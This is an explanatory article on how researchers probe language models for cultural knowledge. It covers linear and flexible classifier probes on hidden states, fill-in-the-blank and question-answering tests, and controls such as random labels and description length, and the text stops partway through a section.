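# Probing large language models for cultural knowledge: from classifiers to fill-in-the-blank tests to question answering

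## What is a probe, and what counts as cultural knowledge?

Probing means testing a trained language model to find out what it has learned. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers adjust until the model predicts words in text well. Anything else it learns along the way, from Turkish grammar to the names of Finnish gods, is stored in the same numbers. Nobody can look it up there, so researchers have to infer it from tests. In the 2020s many of these tests have focused on culture, because people in very different societies now use the same few models, and because most comparisons have found that the models do better on Western culture than on any other.

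### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. An uncommon name often takes two or more. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every list based on the surrounding tokens, so the word "bank" can have different lists in sentences about rivers and loans. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the numbers already in the list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

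BERT-base, an early Google model that *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) examines layer by layer, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) records 35 layers of 2,560 numbers each from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. That makes almost 90,000 numbers for a single token, and a person reading them would not recognize any facts.

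BERT is an encoder model, which means that it reads the text on both sides of a gap. In training, its developers hide some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. GPT, Llama, Gemma and the other models behind present-day chatbots are decoder models. A decoder has only the text to the left to go on, and it predicts the next token; it writes a long answer by adding one token and then predicting again. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use this standard formula, which written out is

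P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose that a name splits into two tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, a probability of 0.8, then the whole name has a probability of 0.4. Longer names multiply more factors and so tend to come out lower, a nuisance whenever names of different lengths compete.

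### Encoded, used, stated

A probe is any test meant to reveal what a trained model has learned, without training the model further. Some researchers use the word only for tests in which a classifier, a small separate program, learns to predict some property from the model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews only this kind. Work on culture also uses the word for tests that ask the model to fill in a missing word or answer a plain question.

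The result of a probe may support three claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the model encodes a piece of information, which a researcher shows by recovering it from the hidden states. The second is that the model can use the information, which requires the information to affect the model's output. The third is that the model states the right answer when asked.

Belinkov explains why the first claim does not imply the second. Researchers train the classifier after the model, and its score doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. A high score therefore shows that hidden states correlate with some property, but not whether that property affects the model's output. Similarly, a listener may be able to infer from a speaker's accent where she grew up, even if that has no bearing on what she is saying. Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. *Representation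 in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding, on which a system represents something only if, among other conditions, it uses the information to perform its task. The paper objects that this ties every claim about representation to one particular task and makes it less general. The dispute is partly about how to define "representation", but under either definition, a classifier may detect information that the model doesn't use.

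What a model encodes can also differ from what it states. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which does not study culture, measured this difference in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to label 920 queries on three scales according to the capabilities they require. For 29.6% of the queries, classifiers trained on the model's hidden states got all three labels right and the model's written answer did not. The reverse happened for 3.6%. The comparison was not quite even, because the classifiers learned from labelled data while the model saw four worked examples in its prompt. Still, the gap is large enough that a wrong answer is not reliable proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

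Even the third claim comes in degrees. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) described everyday situations in 75 countries to three decoder models and named the country. When the models chose between two courses of action, they picked the locally documented one in 76% to 87% of cases. When they wrote advice freely, judges found it in line with the local norm in only 58% to 75% of cases. The figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would score 50% in the first task, but it plainly matters whether "the model says it" means choosing an option or producing the answer unaided.

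### Proxies for culture

Cultural knowledge is harder to label than grammar, where a researcher can usually say whether a word is a noun. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Some used a broad description, culture as the way of life that sets one group of people apart from another, which is hard to dispute but impossible to score. The papers instead measured proxies, or measurable stand-ins for culture, which can be identified from their datasets.

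Adilazuarda and colleagues sort the proxies into two groups. Demographic proxies specify whose culture is being studied. Region (in 37 papers) and language (in 35) were by far the most common, and 17 papers used both. Semantic proxies specify the subject matter, such as food, clothing or social etiquette. For these, Adilazuarda and colleagues borrow a list of 21 domains of meaning that vary strongly between cultures. Every study uses both kinds of proxy, even if only implicitly. For example, a study of festivals in Indonesia combines a topic with a country.

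Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values. The survey suggests this is partly because questionnaires on values already existed. It found no work on kinship, time or quantity, though all three differ a good deal between societies.

A score therefore measures only performance on the proxy. A model may name every god in the Finnish pantheon and still give poor advice about a Finnish funeral. Countries and languages also correspond only roughly to cultures. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) use each of 13 languages to represent one country, such as German for Germany and Urdu for Pakistan. They acknowledge that this ignores speakers elsewhere, including emigrants.

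Adilazuarda and colleagues take a deeper limit from anthropology, which distinguishes thin from thick description. A thin description reports what a group of people do, as seen from outside, and a thick description adds how they understand what they are doing. Almost any test item that a computer can mark is thin. For example, one record in the dataset of Arif and colleagues describes Indonesians as not opening a present in front of the giver. A model may pick the matching option without understanding what this restraint means to the host or guest.

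Knowing a population's values, such as what people in Egypt think about religion, is also different from the opinion a model gives when asked for its own. The same questionnaire can be used to study both. For example, the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, includes a question about whether it can be justifiable to claim government benefits one isn't entitled to. A researcher can put that question to a model directly or ask what people in a given country believe about it, but only the second version tests the model's knowledge of the country.

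In practice, studies have often failed to separate the two. Arora and colleagues turned survey questions into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ____", translated them, and compared the model's preference for "important" or "unimportant" with survey results from the matching country. Only the language of the sentence indicated a culture, so a score could reflect what speakers of German value, or what the model would say about home life to anyone who wrote in German. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) adopted the method and classed it as descriptive ethics, which records people's values without judging them. That label describes the test's aim, but it doesn't settle which of the two a score reflects.

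Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared these readings in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, varying only the framing, and measured the distance between each model's answers and those of people in the country concerned on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's default answers, in English and with no country named, were about 0.34 away. Telling the model that its user came from the country brought its answers 0.007 closer, asking it to answer as a person from there brought them 0.031 closer, and asking it to predict what such a person would say brought them 0.073 closer. The choice among these three framings made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prediction worked best for the other models, so a test that asks for a model's own view will tend to understate what it can report about other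 people's views. Part of the remaining distance reflects disagreement within the country rather than the model's ignorance, because the model gives a single answer and the distance can reach zero only if everyone in the country agrees.

### The Finnish sky god in three forms

Ukko is the sky god of Finnish mythology. This is a small fact with a short answer, and each of the three main forms of probe can test for it. The classifier sentence and the question below follow templates from *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), a study of mythology in 18 models. The fill-in-the-blank sentence is an illustration on the same pattern.

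| Form | Text that the model receives | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier probe | "Ukko embodies the role of the supreme sky god." | Whether a classifier, working from the hidden states for "Ukko", picks Finnish out of ten cultures |
| Fill-in-the-blank probe | "In Finnish mythology, the supreme sky god is ____." | How much probability the model gives to "Ukko" |
| Question-answering probe | "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the supreme sky god?" | Whether the model answers "Ukko" |

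In the first form, the researcher runs many such sentences through the model and saves the hidden states, ignoring anything the model writes. The researcher then trains a classifier on the states for names with known cultures and tests it on new names. The sentence must not contain the word "Finnish", or the classifier could pick up the label from the text. In the second form, the model predicts a missing word, as it was trained to do. The gap can be anywhere in the sentence for an encoder but must be at the end for a decoder. In the third form, the model answers a question, which may be open-ended or multiple choice. If it is multiple choice, Perun, the corresponding Ukrainian god, would be a harder wrong option to rule out than a random name.

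The classifier task gives the name and tests for the culture, while the fill-in-the-blank and question-answering tasks give the culture and test for the name. A person might recognise Ukko as Finnish but be unable to recall the name when asked, so any comparison of the scores has to allow for this difference.

A single reply also doesn't settle what a model knows, since changing the wording of the question or the procedure for picking tokens may change the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible but incorrect one, and define knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, a model that scores the correct answer, Ukko, above Zeus and Perun but below Thor knows the sky god to degree two thirds. The scores may come from the output probabilities or from a classifier on the hidden states,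 so the same measure can be used for both.

Even this item has a small inconsistency. Chelombitko and colleagues call the role "the supreme sky god" in their text, but their full list of entries has the thunder god's weapon under the same catalogue number. The difference matters little for Finland, because Ukko rules both sky and thunder, but the Indian entry is Vajra, a thunderbolt.

### The order in which the methods came

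*How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual history of probing in three stages. Early researchers trained classifiers on a model's intermediate representations. Fill-in-the-blank probes spread when encoder models arrived, because these models learn by filling gaps. Question answering became popular with decoder models, which generate text. In the paper's own benchmark, models match comparable items across cultures, such as the American bridal veil and the Chinese honggaitou.

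The progression from classifiers to fill-in-the-blank tests to question answering holds up as a history of probing in general. Belinkov traces the first classifier studies to 2015 and says the method took a stable form in the years just after. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, date the use of blanks for retrieving facts about the world to 2019. But the early classifiers looked for parts of speech, sentence structure and aspects of meaning, not cultural knowledge. The closest exception is *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests whether a simple model can predict coordinates, population and shared borders from the representations of city and country names. These are facts about geography rather than about how people live.

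In work on culture, fill-in-the-blank tests and tests of generated text instead began at about the same time. When Arora and colleagues published their fill-in-the-blank tests in March 2022, they knew of no earlier work that compared values across cultures in this way. *GeoMLAMA*, which probes multilingual models for everyday knowledge that varies from place to place, followed in May. Tests of generated text were also under way by then. Arora and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-3 passages expressing a clear value and found that its output drifted towards values dominant in the United States. Blanks remained in use, and a 2024 study by Choenni and colleagues used 237 of them.

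Researchers applied classifiers to culture last, after fill-in-the-blank tests and question answering. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies of culture that looked inside a model. A keyword search can miss papers, but later researchers describe the same gap. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in research on individual neurons, and Jackson and colleagues (2026) report that probing studies had rarely examined attributes such as nationality.

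Researchers began returning to internal methods in 2025, though not at first with classifiers in the strict sense. The study of culture neurons looked for units in a network that respond to a particular culture, and *CulTrace* (2025) describes a way to have a model generate a description of the culture a given layer encodes. Linear classifiers for culture followed in 2026. In March, *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reported classifiers that assign statements about cultural practices to one of 22 countries. Their scores were modest but far above the 4.5% expected from guessing. The nationality study by Jackson and colleagues came out in April and the mythology study in August.

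By that time, researchers studying grammar had argued for years about what a classifier's score means, and those studying cultural knowledge could use the same safeguards. Jackson and colleagues, for example, retrained their classifier on shuffled labels to see how well it scored when there was no real pattern to learn. They also compared it with a classifier that was given only the words of the text.

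## How does a classifier read culture from a model's hidden states?

### From labelled texts to a score

A classifier study starts with texts whose culture the researcher already knows. Jackson and colleagues had Gemma-3-4b-it itself write 270 introductions to research articles, half in the role of a British researcher or student and half in the role of a Chinese one. They gave each of 45 prompts to every persona so that both halves would cover the same topics. Otherwise, a classifier could have told the British and Chinese texts apart by topic alone.

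Jackson and colleagues then removed the label by discarding the hidden states for the prompt, which named the nationality, and keeping those for the text that the model wrote. This is only a partial remedy because a decoder computes each token's hidden state from everything to its left, so traces of the word "Chinese" in the prompt can persist in all the later states. The classifier may therefore be detecting the instruction as well as any difference in academic style.

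Next, the researcher runs the texts through the model and saves the hidden states. The model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed. If they could change, training the classifier might add the information the researcher is looking for to the model. A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at each layer, but the classifier needs an input of fixed size. Jackson and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, which left 2,560 numbers per text at each layer. Arif and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token before the model's answer, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Averaging can dilute the contribution of a single informative word in a long text. The last token's hidden state is informative only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to it.

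Sometimes subtracting one hidden state from another can reveal cultural information without a classifier. Arif and colleagues took the hidden state for a situation with the country named and subtracted the one for the same situation without it. In all three models they tested, naming the United States changed the hidden state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The change was 52% to 73% of the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group, which suggests that the models' default is already close to the American case.

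To recover a label, the researcher fits a classifier at each layer on some of the texts and tests it on the rest. Jackson and colleagues used 216 texts to train their classifiers and choose the best layer, and set aside 54 for a single final test. In repeated trials within the 216, the classifier at layer 18 did best, identifying 96.8% of nationalities correctly. It then got all 54 of the remaining texts right. Chance was 50%, because the two nationalities were equally common. The separate test is essential because, with 2,560 numbers per text and only 216 texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random.

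### The formula and a small example

The usual classifier is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b holds one extra number per label. Multiplying a row by the hidden state, number by number, and adding up the results gives that label a score, to which b adds a constant. The softmax function converts the scores s into probabilities that sum to 1:

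pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K))

Here K is the number of labels. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training texts. The loss is zero if the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches 0. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

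Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the labels are Italy and Canada. The training set contains two Italian statements, with states (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two Canadian ones, with states (1, 2) and (1, 3). If all the weights start at zero, each label gets a probability of 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising Italy's weight on the first number and lowering its weight on the second, and doing the opposite for Canada. Suppose it stops when Italy's row is (1, −1), Canada's row is (−1, 1) and b is zero. The classifier then handles three new statements as follows.

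| New statement | Label | Hidden state | Score for Italy | Score for Canada | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato is a must-try dessert. | Italy | (3, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Maple syrup goes into many dishes. | Canada | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Tea is popular. | Canada | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The points where the two numbers are equal form a straight line. The classifier assigns states on one side to Italy and states on the other to Canada, and the tea statement falls exactly on the line. If training continued, growing weights would keep lowering the loss on the four training statements without moving the line. Researchers therefore often add a penalty for large weights, as Jackson and colleagues did.

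### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio developed these probes for networks that classify photographs, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The error falls because a simple classifier can extract the information more easily from later layers, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about a photograph than the layers before it. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion, which would warn a person in time to escape, and a printout of computer code, which would not, even though it contains more information than the picture.

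In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) applied classifiers to ten properties of sentences. Some were superficial, such as the number of words. Others concerned grammar, such as the tense of the main verb, or meaning, such as whether someone had replaced a word with one that didn't fit. For the tense task, they kept the main verbs of the training sentences out of the test sentences, so the classifier couldn't memorize that "said" is past. Even so, a classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained scored 77.7%, against 50% for guessing, because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense.

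They also found that a network with random weights, given ready-made word representations, scored 89.2% on tense, and 89.5% after it learned to translate from English to French. So a high score can depend very little on what a model has learned in training.

Probing then moved from whole sentences to the words and phrases within them. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) gave a classifier the hidden states for phrases such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" and had it predict the relation between them. Their eight kinds of task ranged from identifying parts of speech to deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person. States that reflected the surrounding sentence did much better than representations of isolated words on grammar, but only slightly better on meaning.

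Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked at which layers of BERT each kind of information became available. Parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Information about grammar tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. The order could vary in individual sentences. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifier labelled Toronto as a place at lower layers and as an organization (the sports team) at higher layers.

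### Twenty-two countries

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues give the fullest example for cultural practices in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They started from CANDLE, a large collection of statements about customs around the world, and kept the 22 countries with at least 500 statements each. Many of these statements were repetitive or trivial, such as that Canadian whisky comes from Canada, so they drew only 100 per country at random. They then had GPT-4.1 write another 100 per country on less familiar customs and Gemini-2.5-Pro check them. This left 4,334 statements, or just under 200 per country.

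They next had a language model rewrite the statements without the names of countries, nationalities and places. They then trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at each of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, as it processed the rewritten statements. Layer 40 gave the best macro-F1, 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Scores generally rose towards the later layers, but every layer exceeded 30%.

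F1 combines two fractions. Suppose that a test set contains 40 statements labelled Italy, and that the classifier assigns 32 statements to Italy, 24 of them correctly. Its precision P is 24/32, or 0.75, and its recall R is 24/40, or 0.6. The formula

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

then gives 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average over all the countries, each with equal weight. It therefore punishes a classifier that neglects some of them. If all 22 were equally common, a classifier that always answered "Italy" would be right 4.5% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.4%, since 21 countries would score zero.

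No classifier could reach 100% accuracy on these statements because, as Khanuja and colleagues point out, many describe customs that several countries share. They give "tea is popular" as an example. If a statement fits four countries equally well but the dataset lists it under only one, the best possible classifier will be right a quarter of the time. If half of the statements were like that and the other half were unambiguous, the highest achievable accuracy would be 62.5%.

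Some labels also overlap. The United Kingdom, England and Scotland are separate answers, so assigning a Scottish custom to the United Kingdom counts as a mistake. In many of its errors, the classifier confused neighbouring or culturally similar countries, as one would expect if the statements were ambiguous. The missing 46.8 points therefore don't measure what the model doesn't know. Conneau and colleagues estimated the best possible score for several of their tasks by having a linguist check the labels of 200 test sentences. The estimate was 84% for the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure. A similar check on the country statements would show how much room for improvement there is.

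### Clues that remain without the names

Khanuja and colleagues also analyzed the smaller Gemma-2-2B, looking for the features, or recurring patterns in the hidden states, that carry the most information about the country. When they used only the original CANDLE statements, all of which name the country, 14.11% of the selected features came from the first layer, which mostly registers the words themselves. The share fell to 0.17% when they added statements from GPT-4.1, which was instructed not to name the country.

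But the rewriting instructions called for minimal edits and covered only names. The accompanying examples removed "in Canada" from a statement about maple syrup but left in "maple syrup", and they also kept mentions of gelato and whisky. Dishes, festivals, religions and currencies can all identify a country nearly as well as its name.

Whether such a clue spoils the test depends on how the researcher splits the statements between training and testing. If maple syrup appears in both sets, the classifier can learn from the training labels that it goes with Canada and apply this to the test statements without drawing on any cultural knowledge in the model. If maple syrup appears only in the test statements, the classifier can succeed only if the model represents it similarly to other Canadian things, which would be evidence of cultural knowledge. Conneau and colleagues used different verbs for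 training and testing, and Chelombitko and colleagues tested their mythology classifier on new names. Researchers could do the same with foods and festivals, though it is harder when a statement contains several such clues.

The classifier scores over 30% at every layer, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The model can do little by the early layers to combine words into a description of a custom, so much of the score there probably comes from individual words. But the score rises towards the later layers, which suggests that the model makes the country easier to identify as it processes the statement.

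The statements by GPT-4.1 may contain other clues, because it wrote them one country at a time and may have favoured particular topics or phrases for each, such as table manners for one country and superstitions for another. The statements also reflect what GPT-4.1 associates with each country. Gemini-2.5-Pro could filter out errors, but not necessarily stereotypes that both models share. For this half of the data, a correct classification may partly mean that Gemma and GPT-4.1 make the same associations with a country.

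### Linear or more flexible?

A linear classifier can only divide hidden states along straight lines, or their equivalent in more dimensions. Suppose that the Italian statements in the toy example had the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the Canadian ones (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two countries, although the rule is simple: the numbers have the same sign for Italy and opposite signs for Canada. A more flexible probe inserts an intermediate step, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write as

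p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, the intermediate step can compute g(h₁ + h₂) and g(−h₁ − h₂). Their sum is 2 for both Italian statements and 0 for both Canadian ones, so the final step has an easy job.

One reason to use a more flexible probe is that a model may encode a property in a form that a linear probe misses. Belinkov describes Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. But Hewitt and Liang note that if the hidden states preserve the whole text, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough training data. It could learn to recognize Italian customs from a representation that only listed the words in the text. Its accuracy would fairly reflect the information in that representation but would be poor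 evidence of what the model had computed from the text.

The extra flexibility often improves accuracy only slightly. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, the linear probe scored 97.2% and the flexible one 97.3%, though the flexible one was far better at memorizing random labels. The gain was larger on a more intricate task, finding the word on which another word depends grammatically, where a simple probe scored 89.0% and a flexible one 92.3%. Conneau and colleagues saw a similar pattern. For one of their best networks, flexible probes gained more than three points on only three tasks: measuring the depth of the grammatical structure, detecting a misplaced word and checking the order of clauses.

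Later results differ on whether flexible probes outperform linear ones. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that flexible probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. In *Activations as Features* (2025), which used hidden states to grade essays, linear probes did better throughout.

A flexible probe is most useful for checking a low score from a linear probe. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that links images and text, and finds that a linear probe recovers little about the spatial relations in a caption from the later layers. A flexible probe, which can also detect information in a non-linear form, didn't recover it from those layers either, which makes it more likely that the model had lost it. A country classifier with a low score would need the same check before anyone concluded that the model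 didn't encode the culture.

Cultural datasets are small, which is another reason to begin with a linear probe. Khanuja and colleagues had 4,334 statements in all, while Conneau and colleagues had 100,000 training sentences for each property. For 22 countries and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, a linear classifier has about 56,000 adjustable numbers, while a flexible one with 1,000 intermediate values, Hewitt and Liang's default, has about 2.6 million. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used a compromise of 50 intermediate values, which would need about 129,000 adjustable numbers in the same setting.

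Linear probes also give researchers a way to alter a model's hidden states as well as measure them. Each country's row of weights is a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along it raises the probe's score for that country. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions found by probes in both ways.

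## What does a high classifier score show?

A high classifier score is ambiguous because the classifier learns from labelled examples. It may have learned the link between a word and a country, such as maple syrup and Canada, from those labels. The knowledge would then be in the classifier, and the language model would have contributed little more than the identity of the words.

A related problem, label leakage, occurs when the text that the model reads contains the label or an easy clue to it. A classifier may then score well even if the model knows nothing about the culture. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect both problems, mostly in studies of grammar, and two studies from 2026 show how much these checks help with culture.

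### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a classifier can learn on its own by giving it a control task. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb, at random. A word keeps its random label wherever it occurs. The language model cannot have learned these labels in training, so the classifier has to recognize each word and remember its label. They then define

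selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The linear and flexible classifiers were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but on the random ones the linear classifier scored 71.2% and the flexible one 92.8%. Selectivity was therefore 26.0 points for the linear classifier and 4.5 for the flexible one. The flexible classifier's high accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the classifier was nearly as accurate on the random ones. When Hewitt and Liang cut its intermediate values from 1,000 to 10, its accuracy fell to 80.6% on the random labels but barely changed on the real ones.

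Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the classifier can rely more on memory. On an untrained network running on ELMo's basic word representations, accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6.

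A control task for mythology could assign each god a random culture, labeling Ukko as Japanese in every sentence, for example. A classifier could learn these labels only by memorizing the gods' names, so on a test with new gods, like the one by Chelombitko and colleagues, it could only guess.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A score on random labels also depends partly on the model's representation, because the classifier can remember a word's label only if the hidden state makes the word recognizable.

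### Is the information ever missing?

A more radical objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode a property or the classifier has merely learned the task. If a classifier can learn to predict the property from the states, then the states contain information about it. They measure this information as

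I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the label and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 22 equally common countries, H(T) is log₂ 22, or about 4.46 bits. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a classifier's expected cross-entropy loss on new data can never be lower. If the loss is 2.5 bits, the states must contain at least 1.96 bits of information about the country. A better classifier gives a closer estimate, hence their preference for complex ones.

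They then show that this quantity cannot be used to measure what the model has added. Processing a text cannot create information about its label. If every sentence also produces different hidden states, as is almost certain in practice, then someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its states, so the two must contain exactly the same amount of information about the label. The states for a statement about gelato therefore contain as much information about the country as the statement itself, even if the model has never learned where gelato comes from.

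Pimentel and colleagues therefore also measured how much the states add to a simpler representation. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. FastText left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages tested and slightly worse in the rest. A worse result is impossible in theory but can happen when the classifier has limited training data. BERT did better in all eleven languages at identifying the grammatical relation between two words, but the gain never exceeded about 12%.

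These results suggest that most of the information about a word's part of speech is in the word itself. The same may be true of dishes and festivals, so a study of cultural statements should compare its classifier with one given only the words.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalizing memorization, which is a normal part of knowing a language. Cultural knowledge depends on memorization even more, since nobody can work out from general principles that Ukko is Finnish. But it still matters whether the language model or the classifier has memorized the fact. Belinkov notes that, despite this dispute, Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two methods of control almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

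### How hard is the information to extract?

Pimentel and colleagues concede that a model may make information easier to extract, but they leave open how to measure this. Voita and Titov (2020) propose a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the states, her message can be short.

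In the version that is easiest to apply, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Both of them then train the same classifier on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next. They retrain it on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The sum covers all the later labels, and each probability comes from the classifier trained on the blocks before it.

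Suppose 100 texts each have one of two possible labels, and the labels are sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the classifier then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 9.7 and 4.4 bits, for a total of about 24. If a second set of labels is harder to learn, so that the probabilities in those blocks are 0.5 and 0.8, the total is about 59 bits. In both cases the final classifier could get every label in the third block right, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

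Voita and Titov found such a difference when they repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a flexible classifier. On ELMo's first layer, the classifier scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the message took 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones. On the word representations below that layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their message was much longer (302,000 bits against 173,000). Of the ten classifier designs Voita and Titov tried on these word representations, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten produced shorter messages for the real ones.

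Description length suits the small datasets common in work on culture because it shows how quickly a classifier can learn the pattern. However, it does not protect against leakage. If the text contains the word "Chinese", a classifier will quickly learn to use it, and the description length will be short.

### From single words to whole texts

Hewitt and Liang's control task depends on words that recur with the same label. A statement about a custom usually occurs only once, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to properties of whole sentences. Some researchers use a simpler version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If each input is a separate text with its own random label, nothing the classifier learns from the training texts helps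 it label new ones. Even a very powerful classifier should do no better than guessing on the new texts, so its score there is a poor measure of its capacity to memorize.

Aduah and Meyer tested classifiers for parts of speech in six African languages by comparing their accuracy on real labels with their accuracy on random ones. Accuracy on the real labels was high overall, but for Igbo it was no higher than on the random labels at some layers. For the topics of news articles, they instead compared each model with an untrained network. The models generally did better, but some layers did worse in Luganda.

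Another option is to identify what else a classifier could exploit and design the random labels to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its classifiers predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 classifiers in the main analysis score higher than this second control.

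Researchers could treat dishes the same way. They could assign one random country to every statement about rice to see how much a classifier gains from recognizing rice. They could also shuffle the real countries among the statements about rice. A classifier that scored higher on the original labels than on the shuffled ones would have to be using something beyond the name of the dish, such as how people cook it or when they eat it.

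### A British or a Chinese writer

Jackson and colleagues applied several of these checks to their classifier, which distinguished texts by supposed British and Chinese academics with 96.8% accuracy. When they retrained it 100 times, shuffling the labels each time, its accuracy averaged 49.9%, so its selectivity was 46.9 points.

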